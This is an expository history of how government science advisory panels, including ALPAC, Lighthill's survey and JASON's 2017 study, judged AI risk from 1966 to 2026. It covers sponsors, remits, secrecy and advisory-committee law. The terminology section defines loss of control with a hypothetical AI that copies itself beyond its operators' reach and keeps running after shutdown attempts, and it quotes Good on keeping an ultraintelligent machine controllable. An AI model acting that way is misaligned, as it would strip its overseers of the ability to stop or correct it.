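# How government science advisers have judged the risks of advanced AI, 1966 to 2026

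## Who advises governments on science, and how a study is made

A science advisory body is a panel of outside experts that gives a government technical advice but has no power to make decisions. Governments have asked such panels about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences told the US government that machine translation was not worth its cost. Later panels considered research budgets, robot weapons, competition with China, the effects of AI on jobs and rights, and eventually the chance that people could lose control of the most capable systems.

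The panels gave very different answers. They also differed in their members, in how much of their work stayed secret, in who paid and in what they were asked. The sponsor is the office that commissions and pays for a study and receives its report. The remit is the question a panel has to answer, as set out in its terms of reference, charter or founding law. The framing is the kind of problem a report takes AI risk to be, such as wasted money, an unreliable weapon or a race the country might lose. A framing can come from the evidence, the panel's members or the wording of the remit, and readers need to know something about how a panel works to tell these sources apart.

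### Four kinds of body

JASON, a standing panel that works under contract, is unusual among American advisers because physicists, rather than the government, created it. About 20 of them founded the group in January 1960, and its own management has picked new members ever since, according to Finkbeiner's *JASON past, present, and future* (2011). (The name comes from the Greek myth and is not an acronym.) Members hold top-secret clearances and spend six weeks of each summer in La Jolla, California, working on technical questions from government agencies. Finkbeiner counted 30 to 40 members. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a Pentagon notice from May 2026, gives about 70, probably because it includes senior advisers who no longer come every summer. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation has long held the contract and handles the proposals, the classified computers and the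 delivery of reports.

A standing federal committee is part of the government it advises. The Defense Science Board, which the Pentagon founded in 1956, served the secretary of defense until 2026, when the department merged it into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) serves the White House, and each president forms a new one. The current order (Federal Register, 2025) allows up to 24 members, requires the Department of Energy to pay the costs, and expires after two years unless the president extends it.

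Congress can also create a temporary commission by law, with a set subject and deadline. The main example for AI is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which worked from 2018 to 2021. International panels are the newest kind of advisory body. Britain launched the best known, the International AI Safety Report, at a summit of governments in 2023, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.

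| Body | Founded | Sponsor | Who appoints members | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | 1960 | Whichever agency orders the study; the Pentagon usually provides the main contract | JASON itself | Nothing |
| Defense Science Board | 1956 | The Pentagon's research and engineering office | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Charter, meeting notices, minutes and reports, apart from classified matter |
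| PCAST | 1990 under this name | The White House | The president | The same |
| NSCAI | 2018 | Congress, with Pentagon money | Members of Congress (12 of 15) and the secretaries of defense and commerce (3) | Its reports, with classified annexes allowed |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | The British government, on behalf of the participating states | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The whole report |

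### The life of a study

A JASON study begins when an agency brings a problem and the two sides negotiate the question. According to Finkbeiner, the question has to be well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and the answer has to rest on equations and scientific first principles. JASON declines to advise on policy and doubts that it can do useful social science. These limits apply from the start, so JASON can study whether a satellite can detect a missile launch, but not whether a country should build a certain kind of machine at all, however much its members may know about it.

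Federal committees have less room to negotiate. The *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter* of the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense) confines the successor to the Defense Science Board to "specific, written tasks" from three senior officials. PCAST's current founding order goes further and supplies some of the framing, calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in its opening section. The section on PCAST's duties is much broader and doesn't oblige members to agree with the preamble, but they will almost certainly recognize what the president who appointed them hopes to hear.

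Around 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) told JASON to admit three particular people as members. DARPA was then JASON's main channel for contracts and the source of nearly half its budget. JASON refused, saying the three did not meet its criteria. DARPA ended the relationship, and JASON survived only because a more senior Pentagon office took over the contract.

Sponsors can stop funding JASON even though they cannot choose its members. This happened again in 2019, without a dispute over membership, when the Pentagon's research office let JASON's contract lapse. According to a letter quoted by Defense One (2019), the office now needed only one study, whereas the old contract had let other agencies order about 15 a year. *JASON Abides* (Federation of American Scientists, 2020) reports that Congress then directed the department to keep using JASON, and that the House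 added $3 million when the department requested no money for it.

The sponsor of a study by the Pentagon's board helps choose both the question and the members. Under the 2026 charter, the under secretary for research and engineering may write the board's tasks, gathers names of possible members, and reviews the shortlist with the department's White House liaison. The secretary or deputy secretary appoints the members and may change the membership to suit the assigned work. This flexibility is sensible because a study of hypersonic missiles needs different people from a study of software. It would also let an official leave out a known critic without any difference in the paperwork.

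The members then hear briefings from the sponsor's staff, other agencies, companies and academics. The sponsor's interest can influence the study less visibly at this stage, because the people who know a programme best are often the people who run it. The JASONs told Finkbeiner that classified science is done in small, isolated groups without outside peer review, and so risks losing touch with reality. They regard checking such work as their niche, but because the work is secret, few outsiders can notice when the JASONs make a mistake.

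The panel argues, calculates and writes a draft. In a federal committee, a task force usually writes the draft, and the parent board debates and adopts it. Some contracts let the sponsor comment on the draft, which can correct factual errors but also soften a conclusion. Security officers review the text before anyone outside the government may see it. They may mark the whole report as classified, clear it for release, or clear a version with passages removed.

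Finally, the sponsor receives the report and, in JASON's case, owns it. Finkbeiner put the classified share of JASON's studies at between half and three-quarters. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, an archive of the unclassified ones, estimates that about half of all JASON reports are unclassified, which is roughly compatible. Some unclassified reports carry other restrictions on their release, and the Federation wrote in 2020 that these and the classified ones together made up the majority of JASON's output. The sponsors have therefore selected which JASON reports the public can read.

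Still, sponsors sometimes want bad news. An official who suspects that a project is failing, and whose own advisory board is too polite to say so, has good reason to pay for a blunt answer. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion", and the Pentagon cancelled an army rail gun on JASON's advice.

### What the law requires

Most American panels work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. Congress passed it because advisory committees had multiplied and many worked out of public view, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024). Agencies reported 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year. The act, now in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), has two main requirements.

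The first is balance. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may influence the advice inappropriately. The agency largely decides which points of view count. The Pentagon board's balance plan promises a variety of "background, experience, and thought" but names no viewpoint the board must include, so a board of engineers who all agreed about AI could probably satisfy it. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, notes that FACA itself contains no conflict-of-interest rule. A separate criminal statute covers members who count as temporary government employees.

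The other requirement is openness. A committee must announce its meetings, admit the public, keep detailed minutes, and make its records available, including drafts and working papers. A federal official must attend every meeting and can adjourn it. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing.

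The exceptions are broad, and most of them apply to defence studies. An agency head may close a meeting that would deal with classified matter if he or she gives written reasons and the committee publishes a yearly summary of its activities. The new Pentagon board closed all three days of its May 2026 meeting, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). Central Intelligence Agency committees are entirely exempt, and the director of national intelligence can exempt others for national security reasons. Under the current regulations, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), members may also meet in private to gather information and do research, which includes many briefings, as long as they do not deliberate.

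FACA's definition of an advisory committee expressly includes "any subcommittee or other subgroup". Yet *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001), the General Services Administration's rule interpreting the act, held that a subcommittee reporting to a parent committee is not an advisory committee, because it advises other advisers and not the government. None of the act's requirements therefore apply to it. The agency, which is in charge of FACA, had taken the opposite position in its earlier regulation. A subcommittee still may not report directly to an official, and its meetings must follow the rules on openness if the parent committee means to adopt its advice without further deliberation. The Defense Science Board did most of its studies through task forces, which count as subcommittees, so the public could at best watch the board discuss a finished draft.

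A panel that a contractor assembles falls outside FACA because the act covers only committees that an agency has "established or utilized". In *Byrd v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), the toxicologist Daniel Byrd sued over a panel that had reviewed the agency's report on benzene. The agency had written the questions, paid the contractor and suggested 24 scientists, and the contractor took four of its six panellists from that list. The D.C. Circuit still ruled for the agency. It held that "established" means the government actually formed the panel, and here the contractor had selected the members. "Utilized" means the agency managed or controlled the panel, which requires more than significant influence.

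The reasoning fits JASON at least as well, though the case did not involve it, because JASON formed itself and takes no nominations from its sponsors. Under that reasoning, JASON needs no charter, need not balance its membership and can meet in private. Bartman (2000), in *Byrd v. EPA*, objected that the ruling lets agencies avoid both openness and the safeguards on independence by hiring a contractor. Bartman had argued Byrd's side and lost, so the complaint is partisan, but it describes the effect correctly. In JASON's case, however, being exempt from FACA may increase independence. FACA gives the public more to read but leaves appointments to officials. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2020 that because JASON picks its own members, no administration can skew its studies by appointing allies.

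Committees of the National Academy of Sciences are also exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) if no agency manages or controls them and the Academy publishes the names of its appointees for comment. Whether FACA applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was disputed until a court held that it did.

### Five terms

The panels use several words loosely, and some of their disagreements depend on what those words mean. *Narrow AI* is a system built for particular tasks, such as a program that only looks for tumours in chest X-rays. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could, for example, do the work of an accountant, a chemist and a novelist, and learn another desk job about as fast as a person would.

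The word *autonomy* causes the most confusion. In defence reports it means a machine's ability to choose actions within limits people have set. A ship's gun that tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, once the crew has switched it on, is autonomous in this sense. Some writers on AGI use the word to mean the ability to set one's own goals, which the gun lacks. A panel can therefore recommend more autonomy in weapons and dismiss worries about autonomous machines without contradicting itself.

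*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its operators cannot reach and keep running after they try to shut it down. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, such as the risk that an engineered disease kills everyone. A loss of control is not necessarily existential, because the escaped system might do little harm.

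### The evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a panel's members, secrecy, sponsor and remit shaped its conclusions. Archives are the best source for what a sponsor wanted before a panel met, but they are open mainly for old studies. Published reports contain the panel's reasoning, except for anything reviewers removed. Court files and financial disclosures can reveal a great deal, but they exist only where someone sued or a law required disclosure. Membership lists show who took part, but not whether a different group would have written something different. The closest thing to an experiment on that is a pair of reports from different bodies on the same question at about the same time, though the questions rarely match exactly. Later events can show whether a panel's prediction was right, but they are much weaker evidence of why, because a panel with a narrow remit and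 a sponsor with a stake in the result can still be right.

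## What the archives show about the ALPAC and Lighthill reports

Historians have studied how two early reports on AI came about. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed machine translation in 1966, and the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council in 1972. Both reports treated the risk of AI as a risk of wasting public money, and each is reputed to have destroyed its field's funding. The evidence on the British report is better because the letters between Lighthill and the council survive.

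### The American report on machine translation

By October 1963, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had been paying for research on computer translation for about ten years. That month, the foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three, for a committee to advise them. The agencies paid for the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964. The Academy published the committee's report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966.

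John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members who served to the end were a psychologist, a linguist, a computer scientist and two former researchers in machine translation, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. Slow progress had disillusioned both men, according to *ALPAC*, a history of the report (Hutchins, 1996). The committee might have been kinder to the field if it had included active researchers, but those who testified gave it little reason to be. Paul Garvin, who had developed a system at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, said he would not advise his company to set up a translation service.

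The agencies asked for advice on research and development "in the general field of mechanical translation of foreign languages", which left the committee free to choose how to judge the work. It could have judged the work as basic science, but chose to judge it as a way to make translation cheaper, faster or better, reasoning that this was why the agencies had been funding it.

A shortage of translations would have mattered by that standard, but the committee found none. About 500 translators registered with the US Employment Service were looking for work. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Federal agencies together spent only about $13 million a year on translation. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanize "a small and already economically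 depressed industry".

ALPAC defined machine translation as going from a source text to a useful translation with no human translating or editing. Nobody had done this for general scientific text, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. The Air Force did run a translation system, but people had to correct what came out, a step called postediting. A 1965 study had given readers the same Russian documents in a human translation, in the Air Force system's raw output and in a postedited version. Readers of the machine versions did worse by every measure:

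| Subject | Version | Accuracy, compared with human translation | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics | Postedited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences | Raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences | Postedited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Postediting helped a good deal in physics, but it hardly improved comprehension in the earth sciences.

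The machine system was also slow. The Air Force took an average of 109 days to process a document with it, mostly because of editing, production and queues between the steps rather than the computer's work. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words, so they would have taken 109 days only for a document of about 34,000 words.

Human translation cost the government between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words. To compare this with raw machine output, the committee added the cost of the readers' time. Human translation cost more at the start, but raw output took about twice as long to read, and the agency paid for the extra time with every new reader. Hutchins reports that human translation was cheaper when there were more than 20 readers. By the same arithmetic, raw output could have been cheaper for a paper that only two or three analysts wanted, but the committee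 did not emphasize this.

Hutchins found other places where the main text was harsher than the evidence in the appendices. In one experiment, eight translators found postediting more difficult than ordinary translation, six found it about the same and eight found it easier. The main text quoted at length one translator who disliked postediting. The committee also printed recent machine translations next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were more readable. The 1954 program could handle only a small set of chosen sentences, whereas the newer systems had to translate an unprepared article on space biology.

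The report's best-known figure also needs correcting. The committee wrote that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over ten years. Hutchins found that the appendix behind this number included linguistics that had little to do with translation, work done in Britain, three conferences and the $59,000 cost of ALPAC itself. Much of the military money had probably gone to computer equipment. He estimated that American machine translation research received about $12 million to $13 million, still a large sum for systems that few people wanted to use.

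ALPAC made nine recommendations for research, all about translation as a practical service. The committee called for, among other things, better ways to measure quality, faster human translation, studies of delays, glossaries and other aids for translators, and a check on whether anyone read the translations. It did not recommend work on fully automatic translation, although it accepted elsewhere in the report that such research could continue "in the name of science".

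Some people at the Academy expected readers to draw broader conclusions than the report did. In July 1966, before publication, the chairman of the Academy committee that had reviewed the report wrote that it might, "read in isolation", end support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. He had therefore asked Pierce to state what the field needed. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread across four or five research centres. The Academy printed the letter at the front of the report.

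### Lighthill's three categories

The Science Research Council was the main funder of research at British universities. By 1971 it was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge, was famous for his work on fluids, and had never worked on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) described his report as a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and conversation.

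Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which included reading printed characters, translating languages and assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, for example by modelling part of the visual cortex. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean a machine or program that imitated some human ability without doing a useful job, such as a mechanical hand that stacked blocks or a program that played chess. The case for AI as a single field depended on B, because A had more in common with engineering, and C with biology, than A and C had with each other.

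Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C. Even there, AI had to compete with ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system built with conventional control methods already did better than human pilots, and its makers had had to convince the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He found that AI programs did well when their programmers had put in a great deal of knowledge about one subject, as with a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He called machine translation the "most notorious" disappointment and cited the American committee's review in support.

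Lighthill was much more critical of category B. Robots needed a lot of computer time to distinguish everyday objects with plainly different shapes, and the best chess programs played at the level of good club amateurs. A general-purpose program that could solve problems over a wide field seemed "as remote as ever". Lighthill expected the field to split over the next 25 years, with A joining engineering, C joining psychology and neurobiology, and B losing its funding. The published survey contains no costed recommendations, and he left decisions on particular projects to the council.

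### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the *combinatorial explosion*. As a program has more facts or options to consider, the number of ways to combine them grows explosively. A search program that has *n* alternatives at every step and must look *r* steps ahead has *n* to the power *r* paths to examine.

Suppose a puzzle has 10 possible moves at each step, and a computer checks a million sequences of moves per second. Looking 5 moves ahead means checking 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences, which takes a tenth of a second. Looking 10 moves ahead means checking 10¹⁰ sequences, which takes nearly three hours, and looking 15 moves ahead means checking 10¹⁵, which takes about 32 years. A computer 1,000 times as fast could look only three moves further in the same time, so faster hardware doesn't help much.

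Programmers avoided this problem with heuristics, rules of thumb that discard most of the options. If a good rule cuts the 10 moves to 2, a search 15 moves deep has only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, sequences and takes about a thirtieth of a second. Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked but objected that people had to supply them. A chess program chose its moves with a formula for scoring positions that came from human players, so he credited the intelligence to people and the speed to the computer. On this view, success in one narrow subject did not indicate that a general program was coming.

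The mathematics is correct, but it only rules out blind search. It does not show whether a program could find good heuristics for itself, as later programs did. Lighthill thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that learned from a large store of knowledge before 2000. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, agreed that no solution was in sight but called Lighthill's doubts about heuristics "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how far the method would go.

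### The replies and the television debate

The council printed Sutherland's comments and three others with the survey, in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Sutherland argued that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not a brain used them or a factory needed them. Robots also had a scientific purpose, because a machine that takes its input directly from the world exposes problems that people otherwise solve for it without noticing. Researchers had not realized how messy most visual scenes were until they tried to make a machine interpret one.

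But Sutherland thought much of British AI was about seven years behind the three leading American laboratories, and that the country had too few first-class people to make good use of, say, £1 million at once. He wanted the council to send young researchers to America, buy the computer that American laboratories used, and support promising individuals for five to seven years.

Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. He thought AI researchers were claiming credit for programming ideas that others had found first, including some from the despised field of machine translation. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh shared Lighthill's doubts about the technology, but thought that programs gave psychologists a new and much more exact way to state their theories. He proposed the name "cognitive science" for this work.

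The angriest reply came from Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight and not for their own sake. He also complained that Lighthill had not asked to see the robots when visiting Edinburgh. In his survey, Lighthill had thanked about 50 people, including the American leaders John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, but Michie said that Lighthill had only read their work and had never asked their opinion.

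Michie also pointed out that the council had received contrary advice. A panel of computer professionals had considered the machine side of AI for the council's 1972 review of computing and recommended special encouragement. The panel and Lighthill, an outsider to the field, answered overlapping questions at about the same time, and the panel was more favourable. That is what one would expect if the choice of advisers affected the advice, though it doesn't show who was right. Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the field, thought the panel's arguments were poor.

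In June 1973 Lighthill defended his views at the Royal Institution in London against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, in a debate televised by the BBC. McCarthy compared AI research to the study of turbulence in fluids, which was part of Lighthill's own subject. Scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, and nobody took this as a reason to stop. As McCarthy remembered it, Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy regretted that the BBC cut the exchange, because it would have shown viewers how quickly Lighthill was prepared to abandon a science. McCarthy also noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers.

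### What the council's letters add

Readers in 1973 could not see what had passed between Lighthill and the council. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, examined Lighthill's papers at University College London and Michie's at the British Library, and found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes it as "quite a strong steer" about the findings the council expected, and says the council was worried about cost. The Edinburgh researchers were already pressing for an expensive American computer.

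The papers also contain a list of people to consult. Everyone Agar names from it was at a British institution, which fits Michie's complaint. Lighthill worked on the survey for 39 full days and charged £12.60 a day. In the spring of 1972 Flowers planned to chair a small group that would include Lighthill, Needham and Sutherland but nobody from Edinburgh. Michie evidently had his own sources, because his papers include 35 pages of Flowers's submission to the council, which an acquaintance had sent him.

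Another find is a 1965 report for the same council in which Michie drew the field as a dumbbell. Advanced automation was at one end, labelled A, and computer-based research on the nervous system was at the other, labelled C, with a bridge and a question mark between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map of AI, directly or indirectly, from Michie, the person his report harmed most.

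Lighthill also wrote in his letters that the council had left all his specific comments on British research out of the published version. The public argument therefore missed most of the British work that the council might cut. In a letter of 1982, Lighthill claimed that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, and he described with some satisfaction how the university had reorganized the work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He blamed the earlier difficulties there for the departure of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. Lighthill was defending himself ten years after the report, but his account suggests that it settled, among other things, a quarrel within one university.

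Agar attributes Lighthill's conclusions mainly to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, rather than to the steer. Lighthill had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory, and had been urging applied mathematicians to keep in touch with users since at least 1962. He would probably have disliked category B without any prompting. The council may have influenced the result most by choosing him, since his views were well known.

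Only archives can supply evidence of what the sponsor hoped for, whom the adviser asked, and what the sponsor removed before publication. They are still incomplete, because people settle delicate matters in conversation. A letter that expresses a hope also doesn't prove that the hope changed anyone's mind. Hutchins's history of ALPAC relies mostly on the printed report, so it can show where the committee's text goes beyond its appendices, but not what the three American agencies wanted to hear.

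### Whether funding collapsed

Hutchins's dates show that some American machine translation projects ended before the ALPAC report and others outlived it, contrary to the usual account that the report ended the research. The projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticized by name, had received no money since 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose" and reported that only a small number of American institutions had projects in the field.

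The decline therefore began before the committee had finished its work, but the report seems to have prevented a recovery. Hutchins holds that it ended substantial government funding for about twenty years, and that interest in machine translation became almost shameful. Work continued in Europe and Japan. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the needs of American agencies reading Russian and ignoring the wider needs of commerce. This resulted from its practical standard, since a finding that Washington had enough translators had little bearing on the needs of a company that sold goods in ten languages.

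The claim is partly right for Britain. An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. It adds that research continued, but the next major effort, which became part of the government's Alvey programme, began only in 1982. Lam (1990) writes in *Lighthill 17 years on* that the report "cast something of a shadow" over AI as a single field in the 1970s.

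Lam, a former civil servant, also suggests how a survey with no costed recommendations could have had this effect. He had served on a government research board and a jury during the same period, and found that the members of both were honest but unsure, and grateful for any firm opinion. He thought Lighthill's survey similarly swayed committees that would otherwise have gone back and forth, and that it had the most influence on the great majority who had never read it.

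The evidence is much weaker for the larger claim that Lighthill set off a worldwide "AI winter". In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field grew steadily during the 1970s. He cites the membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. In a later column for the same magazine, he dates the real slump to the end of the government-funded boom of the 1980s. His membership figures are good evidence against a general collapse, but they can't establish what happened in Britain, where one council controlled most of the money. That would require comparing the council's AI grants before and after 1973.

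### Dangers from AI that worked

Neither report considered what harm AI might do if it succeeded. ALPAC asked only whether translation systems were worth their price. Lighthill had letters from "able and respected scientists" who predicted an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He took these predictions as a sign that the field tended to exaggerate, and he refused to base any decision on speculation about what might happen after 2000.

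The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Lighthill named Good among the people he thanked for helpful work or comments, but did not mention the argument.

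The closest thing to a warning in either report is the last sentence of Longuet-Higgins's reply. He feared that if advanced automation developed without regard to the study of human thought, the results would probably "inflict multiple injuries on human society", but he did not say what the injuries would be.

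## What JASON told the Pentagon about general AI in 2017

In 2016 the Pentagon asked JASON whether science had come close to building machines with general intelligence. The panel answered that it had not, and added that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed". Historians have no letters between JASON and its sponsor comparable to Lighthill's, so the main evidence is the published report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It includes the sponsor's instructions and a list of the people who briefed the panel.

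### The sponsor's questions

The office of Stephen Welby, then assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering, sponsored the study. In their instructions to JASON, his staff complained that intelligent machines worked reasonably well in orderly settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter to the military. They concluded that "we must develop the science base" for AGI. The office then asked four questions, and JASON answered each briefly.

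| What the sponsor asked | What JASON answered |
|---|---|
| Have the breakthroughs happened that would let a general intelligence acquire and organize knowledge? | Generally no. Progress was enormous but went one domain at a time. |
| Is there enough progress on reasoning, planning and problem solving in large, uncertain, open settings? | Deep learning worked in some of them, such as city driving, but nobody had created elements of general intelligence. |
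| Does neuroscience understand social cognition well enough to help engineers build machines that users trust? | No. |
| Does it understand enough to let machines represent their users' goals, plans and perspective? | There was considerable potential, subject to doubts about reliability. |
| Can people trust these systems, and verify that they do what people want? | Methods for checking them were immature. |

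The last question referred to an open letter about AI from January 2015, whose signers included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The sponsor wrote that many leading AI researchers had expressed concern about the pitfalls of AI in the letter. But the sponsor asked only whether engineers could verify and control such systems, not whether AI might endanger humanity. JASON volunteered its opinion on that danger in the introduction. The sponsor's questions therefore explain why JASON wrote about AGI, but not why it dismissed the threat.

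Seventeen people briefed JASON over three days in June and July 2016. Nine came from universities, two from the sponsor's office, five from other government research agencies and one from Google. Seven of the talks had general or human-level AI in the title, so JASON heard from people who worked on it. The last speaker was Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had publicly warned about the risks of advanced AI. His talk was titled "Prospects for General Intelligence". JASON described his system for detecting secret nuclear tests but did not record what he said about those prospects.

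All the briefings were unclassified, and nobody told the panel about weapons or other systems under development at the Pentagon. Secrecy therefore limited what JASON could know, but it could not have hidden much of the panel's reasoning, because the panel had no secret evidence to leave out.

### How deep learning works

JASON wrote for readers with technical training but no knowledge of AI, and devoted much of the report to deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress. A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results, along with a constant *b*:

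*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

In most modern networks, the neuron passes *z* to the next layer if *z* is positive, and passes zero otherwise. Without this last step, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, which cannot learn even a rule as simple as "one or the other, but not both".

To train a network, engineers start with random weights, feed in examples with known answers, and measure the error, for instance as half the square of the difference between the right answer and the network's. They then change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a single neuron has an input of 2, a weight of 0.5 and a constant of zero, so its output is 1, and the right answer is 3. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is (1 − 3) × 2, or −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, and the output becomes 1.8, closer to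 3. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the corresponding change for every weight in a large network, starting from the last layer.

Researchers had all these ideas by the 1980s. JASON credited the breakthrough after 2010 to large sets of labelled examples and graphics processors fast enough to train big networks, both of which they had lacked. Computers' error rate in captioning images fell from 25% in 2011 to about 3% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people.

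### The argument about AGI

JASON's first argument against worrying about AGI was that the field was small. It said AGI's visibility was "disproportionate to its size or present level of success", but gave no count of researchers or dollars. It classed AGI as a minor part of knowledge representation and reasoning, one of seven traditional subfields of AI. This probably described the people who used the label fairly, but it meant that a breakthrough in neural networks would count as progress in another subfield. The classification also fit poorly with a company such as Google's DeepMind, whose declared aim was general intelligence. JASON praised DeepMind's game-playing systems, but no one from the company briefed the panel.

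A small field can also grow quickly. JASON itself pointed out that neural networks had long been a backwater before they came to dominate AI research.

JASON's definition of AGI was stricter than the usual one. JASON took from Wikipedia the idea of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and added the ability to sustain long-term goals and intent. A program that could do anyone's desk work on request would meet the Wikipedia definition, but it might lack the long-term goals and intent that JASON also required.

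JASON's central claim was that the success of deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly". It cited games as evidence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the New York Times reported that if a computer beat a human champion at Go, it would be a sign of something close to real intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in 2016, using neural networks, a search through possible moves and extensive practice. JASON saw no breakthrough in general cognition in that win, and it was right that AlphaGo could only play Go. The example is a good reason not to infer general ability from one impressive feat.

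However, some of JASON's other examples showed one method working across many tasks. A single DeepMind algorithm had learned to play 43 Atari video games from only the screen's pixels and an instruction to raise the score, and it outplayed people at about half of them. Engineers could also take a network trained on one large set of photographs and adapt it to a different task with far fewer examples. JASON's description of recent progress as "domain specific" fits the narrow systems that resulted much better than the quite general method that produced them.

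In one passage JASON came close to contradicting itself. It showed a photograph in which software could pick out the people, estimate their poses and recognize that one of them was playing an accordion, but no software could yet discuss whether a bystander would tip the player. JASON wrote that there was "no clear, bright line" between the two kinds of ability, and that a large enough dataset of human activities might let deep learning discuss the question plausibly, as language models later did. JASON also found that the boundary between AI and AGI "keeps being shifted by AI successes"; if people reclassify every success as ordinary AI, none can count as progress towards AGI.

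The chapter on hardware also describes how the networks that won a yearly image-recognition contest grew from 7 layers in 2012 to 152 in 2015. Accuracy improved with larger networks and more training data, and the main limit on both was computing power. Training a typical network took two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors. Doubling both the network's size and the data would quadruple the work, so increasing both tenfold would take about 100 times as much, or 800 to 1,600 processors for the same two weeks.

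JASON expected chips to improve slowly. By then, a new generation of chips delivered about 20% more computation per unit of energy, compared with 180% in earlier decades. A rich company could still buy more chips, and JASON noted that the Chinese company Baidu had already trained on 128 processors without losing efficiency. But JASON did not ask what a network hundreds of times larger might do. Nobody knew the answer in early 2017, so it was reasonable to write that there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", though less reasonable to treat this as a guide to the long term.

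JASON next said that military robots were "not even a small step" towards AGI. Its examples were an unmanned Navy jet that could land on an aircraft carrier, a 130-foot unmanned ship for tracking submarines, and a South Korean robot sentry that could shoot someone who gave the wrong password. These machines were autonomous only in the sense that they followed complex rules in response to complex inputs, which is also roughly how the Defense Science Board used the word. None of them could choose its own purpose. JASON worried that the Pentagon was confusing the public by calling such weapons autonomous.

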